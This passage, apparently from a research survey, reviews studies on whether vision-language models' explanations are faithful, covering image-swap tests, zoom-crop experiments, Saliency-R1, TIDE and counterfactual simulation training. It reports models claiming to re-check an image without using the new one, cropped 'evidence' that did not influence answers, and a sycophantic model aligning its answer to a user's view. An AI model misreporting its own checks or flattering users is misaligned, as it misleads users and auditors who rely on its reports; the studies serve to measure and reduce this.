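Half of the survey versions asked for a threshold for calling an object by the added color at the start, and half asked at the end. People asked at the start chose 60% on average, and those asked at the end chose 52%. But they began using the added color at much lower levels, about 33% and 26% respectively. Measured against their stated thresholds, people's faithfulness dropped to about 30% for the hardest drawings. GPT-5-mini's lowest score was about 40%, so people did no better on this measure.

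People scored much higher, above 80% at every level of coloring, when the researchers replaced the stated thresholds with ones inferred from people's answers. But this score measures whether people answer consistently, not whether they follow the rule they stated. Suppose someone states a threshold of 60% but calls every apple red once 30% of it is colored. That person breaks the stated rule for every apple between 30% and 60% colored, but never breaks the inferred one. A model that reliably switched at 20% would also get a perfect score, whatever rule it had stated. Nemitz and colleagues report the score based on inferred thresholds only for people.

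They justify it by arguing that people try to follow their rules but overestimate how much of an object is colored. Earlier research found that people overestimate such shares by 10 to 20%. Even if that means percentage points, people would judge a drawing that is 33% colored to be at most 53% colored, which is still below the average threshold of 60%. Overestimation could therefore explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. The researchers also asked only the models, not the participants, to estimate the colored share.

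The two tasks differed in other ways too. People stated one threshold for the whole survey, while models gave a new rule in each trial. People chose from three buttons, including "white", whereas the question to the models listed no options. The "white" button may have reminded people that a white apple was a possible answer.

There is better evidence that people and models treated familiar objects differently. The drawings of objects contained more lines than the simple shapes, so the researchers compared cases with similar amounts of visible color. Four of the models were still 25 to 32 points less faithful on objects in their usual color than on shapes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 points less. For people, the difference was about 2 points and could have been due to chance.

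An inferred threshold wouldn't remove this difference, because a model that switches early for apples and late for triangles isn't following one rule for both. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. Knowledge of an object's usual color interfered with the models' judgments but not noticeably with people's. People's stated thresholds also poorly predicted what they would do.

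### "Let me check the figure again"

Reasoning traces often include statements about what the model is doing, such as taking another look at the image. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such statements are true by secretly swapping the image.

Researchers made 800 pairs of similar images in which one detail changed the answer to a question. In one geometry problem, for example, an angle measured 60 degrees in the first diagram and 50 in the second. Five volunteers each examined 50 of the pairs and found the relevant difference every time.

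After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers added "Wait, let me check the figure again" and some further words to its reasoning, replaced the image with its twin, and let the model continue. The model had full access to the new image because it processed that image from scratch. In the geometry problem, it said it would check the diagram but kept using 60 degrees.

They tested 15 open models: 13 from the Qwen, Kimi and ERNIE families and two based on a Qwen model. These are the results for some of them:

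| Model | Accuracy in normal use | Accuracy after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-Thinking | 79.9% | 19.6% |

The "Thinking" versions, which developers train to reason at length before answering, did better in normal use but worse after the exchange. Longer reasoning seems partly responsible, since accuracy fell as the researchers kept more of the old reasoning. Larger models were not generally better at noticing the change.

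The added sentence might have been unnatural for the models, so Shi and colleagues also swapped the images at points where a model had written something similar itself. The results were about the same or worse. When they swapped in images unrelated to the original, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking noticed the change in only 35.6% of cases.

Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking could use the new image when the request to check it again came from a user in a new message, after the old reasoning had ended as a complete reply. It then got 85.4% right, with the same image and the same earlier reasoning as before.

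A possible explanation is that the models' attention gave too little weight to the image. This weight rose somewhat after the models' own statements about checking, and about twice as much after a user's request. When the researchers doubled the weight in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, accuracy after the exchange increased from 36.6% to 54.8%. Low attention was therefore part of the cause, but the model still did much worse than in normal use.

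A second look at an image is mainly meant to catch mistakes in the first, and a check that misses an entirely different image is unlikely to catch a misread number. This makes the test reasonable, even though images don't normally change while a model is reasoning and a model that has read a diagram correctly may not need to process it again. A reader who trusts an answer more because the model claims to have checked the image is relying on a check that may have had little effect.

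Shi and colleagues couldn't run the main test on closed models, because the companies don't let users insert text into the middle of a model's reply. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, they could test only the version in which a user asks for another look, and the model got 86.1% right, close to its normal 88.5%. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra did follow the swapped picture in Zhang's experiment, so they may be better at correcting their earlier reasoning. But that experiment didn't test whether they look again whenever they write that they do.

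## Can explanations be made more faithful?

NLX-GPT uses one network to generate both its answer and its explanation, so the explanation can draw on the computation behind the answer, but nothing in its training requires this. Other researchers have tried to add this requirement, or to change how a model reaches its answers so that a sensible explanation is more likely to be true. Many report better "faithfulness", but they use the word for very different measurements.

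### Discarding explanations that don't fit the model

In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) used human explanations from VQA-X but filtered out those that didn't match what their model relied on.

Their system first outlines up to 80 objects in a photograph, such as a surfer and a wave. One part weighs the objects by attention and answers the question. Wu and Mooney then froze this part and trained a second one to write explanations from the same weighted features. For each human explanation, they used a method called Grad-CAM to estimate how much each object contributed to the model's answer (the list g_a) and to the probability of the explanation's words (the list g_x). They compared the two lists by their cosine:

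S = cos(g_a, g_x)

They left out explanations with S below 0.3. In their example, the answer depends mainly on the surfer, so they keep an explanation that focuses on the surfer and drop one that focuses on the waves. They also dropped questions that the model had answered wrongly, which left about 15,000 of the 29,000 explanations. For these, they added 1 − S to the training loss to bring the two lists closer together. When the system explains an answer, it links nouns in the text to the objects that had the most attention as it wrote them.

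To test the links, Wu and Mooney used a different method, LIME. They blanked out random sets of objects 256 times per example, used the results to estimate which objects had most influenced the answer, and compared these with the objects linked to the explanation. With two influential objects per example, the similarity was 0.60 after training on 15,000 randomly chosen explanations, 0.65 after training on the filtered ones, and 0.71 when the extra loss was added.

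This tests one aspect of faithfulness, because it alters the answering part's input and doesn't reuse the training measure. The gain is modest, though, and most of the score was there without the filter. Average S also rises, from 0.38 to 0.56, but this result is less convincing than it looks because the training pushes S up.

Both tests check only which objects an explanation refers to. The explanation "because he is riding a wave" could link to the right surfer even if the model had relied on his wetsuit. The filter also can't supply an explanation that no annotator wrote. If a model calls a meal unhealthy because of the paper plate, the filter may reject every sentence about the hot dog, but the system still has no sentence about the plate to learn from.

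*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes text-only methods built on a similar idea, in which highlighted parts of the input guide the written explanation.

### Writing a rationale before the answer

In *Rapper*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the answer depend on written reasons. The first of their system's two networks takes the photograph and question and writes a rationale. The second takes that rationale along with the photograph and question, and writes an answer followed by an explanation.

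VQA-X contains no rationales, so a language model, LLaMA-65B, generated them from each question, its correct answer and the human explanation. A rationale was kept if a separate model could answer the question correctly from it. LLaMA-65B never received the photographs, and the network trained on its rationales sometimes described things that weren't there. Given a photograph of a clear sky and the question "Is it cloudy?", this network wrote that the presence of clouds suggested cloudy weather, and a second network answered "yes".

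The next stage used reinforcement learning to correct this. With r for the rationale, x for the system's explanation, and a\* and x\* for the correct answer and the human explanation, the main reward was

R = p(a\* | i, q, r) + CIDEr(x, x\*)

after rescaling both terms. The first term favors rationales that make the correct answer more probable, and the second favors explanations worded like the annotator's. After this stage, the system cited the absence of clouds and answered "no".

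The first term makes the rationale serve a purpose, which ordinary imitation doesn't. But a rationale can serve that purpose by stating the answer. A typical one reads, "The presence of a toilet in the room suggests that it is a bathroom". When Chang and colleagues passed their rationales to another model, mPLUG-Owl, its accuracy on VQA-X rose from 68.3% to 74.5%. The rationales clearly influenced mPLUG-Owl, but it may simply have copied their conclusions.

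Their measure of faithfulness is RefCLIPScore, which rates how well an explanation matches the photograph and the human explanation, so it measures grounding and similarity to human text. The full system scored 67.05, and a version without either training stage scored 66.00. Human raters gave the full system 0.859 for faithfulness, compared with 0.811 for an earlier system, but they were asked whether the explanation justified the answer, which is a question about plausibility. The two training stages raised answer accuracy from 85.0% to 87.3%.

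None of these measurements tests faithfulness, which would require altering the rationale and checking whether the answer changed to match. The explanation that Chang and colleagues evaluated still comes after the answer. A reader who wants to know what influenced the answer would do better to ask for the rationale.

### Do zoomed-in images influence the answer?

Some newer models can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while they reason, which researchers call thinking with images. If a model zooms in on a street sign and then reports the text on it, the crop looks like a record of the evidence. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) lists this as an advantage of visible zooming, because the crop shows which region the answer is based on.

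*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tested whether the crops matter in two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. The researchers either replaced each crop with one from the wrong place and kept the model's text, or kept the crops and inserted mistakes into the text. Wrong crops barely changed accuracy, while mistakes in the text changed it much more.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the crops. If the model has already written "the sign says 40", it no longer needs the crop, even if it got the number from there. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided this problem by returning a random crop of the same shape every time a model asked to zoom in, so that the model never received the right one. These are their results on V\*, a benchmark of small details in large photographs:

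| Model | No zooming | Normal zooming | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

The earlier finding holds for DeepEyes and largely for Pixel Reasoner, but not for all models that zoom. The last three models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and tried again, in many cases until they reached the limit on requests. Mini-o3 did so in 84.8% of its attempts. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from missing answers. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at the limit, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal.

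They also examined single crops. Before and after each one, they measured the gap g between the probability of the correct option and that of the strongest wrong option. They compared the real crop with a random one after identical text:

Visual Evidence Gain = g(after real crop) − g(after random crop)

For DeepEyes, the gap grew by an average of 0.412 with the real crop and 0.359 with the random one, so most of the growth didn't depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew by 0.200 with the real crop and 0.001 with the random one, so its crops did supply evidence. But 64% of its requests came when the gap was already above 0.95, and those crops could add very little. A reader can't tell from the crop alone whether it influenced the model's answer or came after that answer was effectively settled.

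*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* attributes unfaithful reasoning to training that rewards models for including image crops, relevant or not. It proposes rewarding a model when another model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and when the crops contain little beyond what is needed to answer it. This should produce better evidence. However, the first condition is the sufficiency check that the paper also uses to score faithfulness, and passing it doesn't show that the crops influenced the original model's answer.

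*CodeV* (2025) has a looser standard. It counts a correct answer as faithful if GPT-4o finds the relevant object in any of the crops. This measures grounding, and DeepEyes could do well on it even though its accuracy is the same with random crops.

### Rewarding influence from the right region

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for drawing on the part of the image that people consider relevant. The method first estimates how much each image patch contributed to each word the model wrote. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, attention layers add information from earlier tokens to the state that determines the next word. The method adds up the direct contributions of each image token across all attention layers, ignoring negative contributions. This requires no extra run of the model, so it is fast enough to use in training.

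They then trace influence from the image through the reasoning to the answer. Let A_vt contain the attention weights between image patches and reasoning words, and A_ta those between reasoning words and answer words. The combined weights are the matrix product

A_va = A_vt A_ta

Suppose a model's reasoning contains just the words "sausage" and "plate" before it answers "no". The hot dog patch has a weight of 0.6 for "sausage" and 0.1 for "plate", and the table patch has 0.1 and 0.5. The weights of the two words for "no" are 0.7 and 0.2. Then

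hot dog → "no": 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.44

table → "no": 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.17

To produce a heatmap, the method calculates each patch's contribution using such weights in place of the ordinary attention weights. The reward is the share of the heatmap that falls inside a human-drawn box around the relevant region. If the other factors in the calculation are equal, a box around the hot dog gives a reward of 0.44 / 0.61, or about 0.72. The model is also rewarded for correct answers and the right format.

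Gong and colleagues tested whether their basic heatmaps identify influential pixels. They removed the 5% of pixels that each of several methods rated highest, then measured how probable the model's original output remained. A score of 100 means no change, and 0 is the level for a blank image. On a captioning dataset, the score fell to 71.0 with their method and to 76.4 with the next best. This supports the heatmaps for captions, but it doesn't test the longer chain from image to reasoning to answer.

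On new questions, the average share of the heatmap inside the box was 19.3% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 30.1% for Saliency-R1. Similar training without the heatmap reward reached 25.3%. Gong and colleagues present this as better interpretability, but they rewarded the same measure during training. The model may have learned to use the right region, or it may have learned attention patterns that score well without changing other parts of its computation. Deleting the region inside the box and checking whether the trained model's answers worsen more than the original model's would help distinguish these possibilities.

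The reward can also fail to penalize a model that bypasses its own reasoning and goes straight from image to answer. Gong and colleagues expect such a model to get a low score, but the score is a ratio. If ten times less information flowed through the reasoning, both 0.44 and 0.61 would shrink by the same factor and the model would still get 0.72.

Saliency-R1 did 1.5% better on average across nine benchmarks than the version without the heatmap reward, which is some independent evidence that directing a model to relevant regions helps it answer. This could also make ordinary explanations more faithful, since a model that uses the hot dog to answer can truthfully mention it. But the reward never compares the written reasoning with the heatmap, so the model could attend to the right region and still misdescribe the information it used.

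### Why training tolerates ignoring the image

According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, models answer questions about missing images partly because the usual training loss makes it cheap to ignore images. The lowest average loss a model can reach depends on how uncertain the answer remains given what the model uses. The price of ignoring the image is therefore

extra loss = H(a | q) − H(a | i, q)

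H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the difference is the amount of information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the answer to "Is this a healthy meal?" is "no" for 90% of the training photographs, and each photograph shows enough to determine the answer. A model that uses the photographs perfectly has a loss of 0. A model that ignores them can get its average loss down to 0.33 by always giving "no" a probability of 0.9. If the answer were "no" 99% of the time, a model could reach a loss of 0.06 without the photographs, so training would do little to make it use them.

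This concerns the best loss a model could reach, so it doesn't prove that real models end up ignoring images. It also applies much more to some questions than others. Across the study's ten subject areas, access to the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 points.

Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not depend on how the model would handle them. When an image is missing or does not match the question, the model may therefore answer as if it had received a typical image for that question.

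The remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. In the first, the component that feeds images to the language model learns to match questions with the correct images. In the second, each question appears with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same subject area, and a wrong one from another area. The model has to answer when the image is correct and decline in the other three cases.

In 15 training runs on ten models, mirages fell from between 45% and 88% of the invalid images to between 3% and 18%. A separate experiment with only the second stage, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shows which training examples were responsible:

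| Training examples | Mirages: blank image | Mirages: wrong image, same area | Mirages: wrong image, other area | Declined with proper image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Proper images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Proper and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

More training on ordinary questions made the problem much worse, as the argument implies. Training on blank images taught the model to recognize them but did not help it with wrong images. With the full remedy, the model declined more than a fifth of the questions it should have answered, though this share varied a lot between runs. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

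The first stage has less support. Used without the second stage, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. A mathematical proof shows that a contrast between images rules out ignoring them, but it covers a different version of the contrast from the one in TIDE. When the researchers tried the version in the proof, mirages stayed near their original level.

The study measured whether models decline to answer, not whether their explanations are faithful. Declining prevents one kind of unfaithful explanation, in which a model describes an X-ray it never received. But a model can learn to recognize an unsuitable image and still answer from the question's wording when the image is suitable. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, the trained model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

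### Training explanations to predict behavior

The most direct approach is to reward explanations that help predict the model's other answers, as a faithful explanation should. The main experiments so far have used only text models.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues, such as a professor's opinion, to questions with two possible answers. They ran a model on each question with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the run with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and Hase and Potts kept the rewrite only if it led the simulator to the right prediction. They then trained the first model to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and avoid reasoning that misled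 the simulator.

They scored the results by combining two rates, so that a model couldn't do well by blaming the cue every time:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared)

For gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the simulator detected 87% of the cases in which the cue had changed the answer, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The training also worked on cues that were new to the model.

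In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model agrees with the user, and its reasoning mentions the user's opinion but not its influence on the answer. After training, the model reasons that eating the donut was inconsiderate, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gives the same answer as before. The model is still just as sycophantic, but the sycophancy is now visible in its reasoning, which is a real improvement for an auditor. Saliency-R1 takes the opposite approach and tries to improve the evidence behind the answer.

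The benefits were much smaller without planted cues. When the simulator had to predict answers to varied related questions, its accuracy improved by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from its reasoning becoming more informative. Cues against an option were also difficult. Qwen3-235B's score on these rose only from 53% to 57%, while its score on cues in favor of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

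In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on causes of behavior that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched ordinary conversations for odd behavior, then edited the prompts to find its cause. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

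One study trained two Qwen models to explain their own earlier replies by listing causes and the edits that would reveal them. Five other models then predicted the effects of edits with and without these explanations. Before training, the explanations didn't help. After training, they helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. The Qwen models had learned this style from well-tested explanations but hadn't tested their own.

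By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found favorable results for untrained models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since the models in Mayne's study explained decisions about structured records, while those in their own study explained unusual behavior in open-ended conversations.

Training was more successful when the models only had to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their behavior, rather than write an explanation. They improved substantially on new cases, including hints like those Hase and Potts used. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behavior, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The models may therefore have learned about their own behavior from examples, much as an outsider would, without any special access to their own workings.
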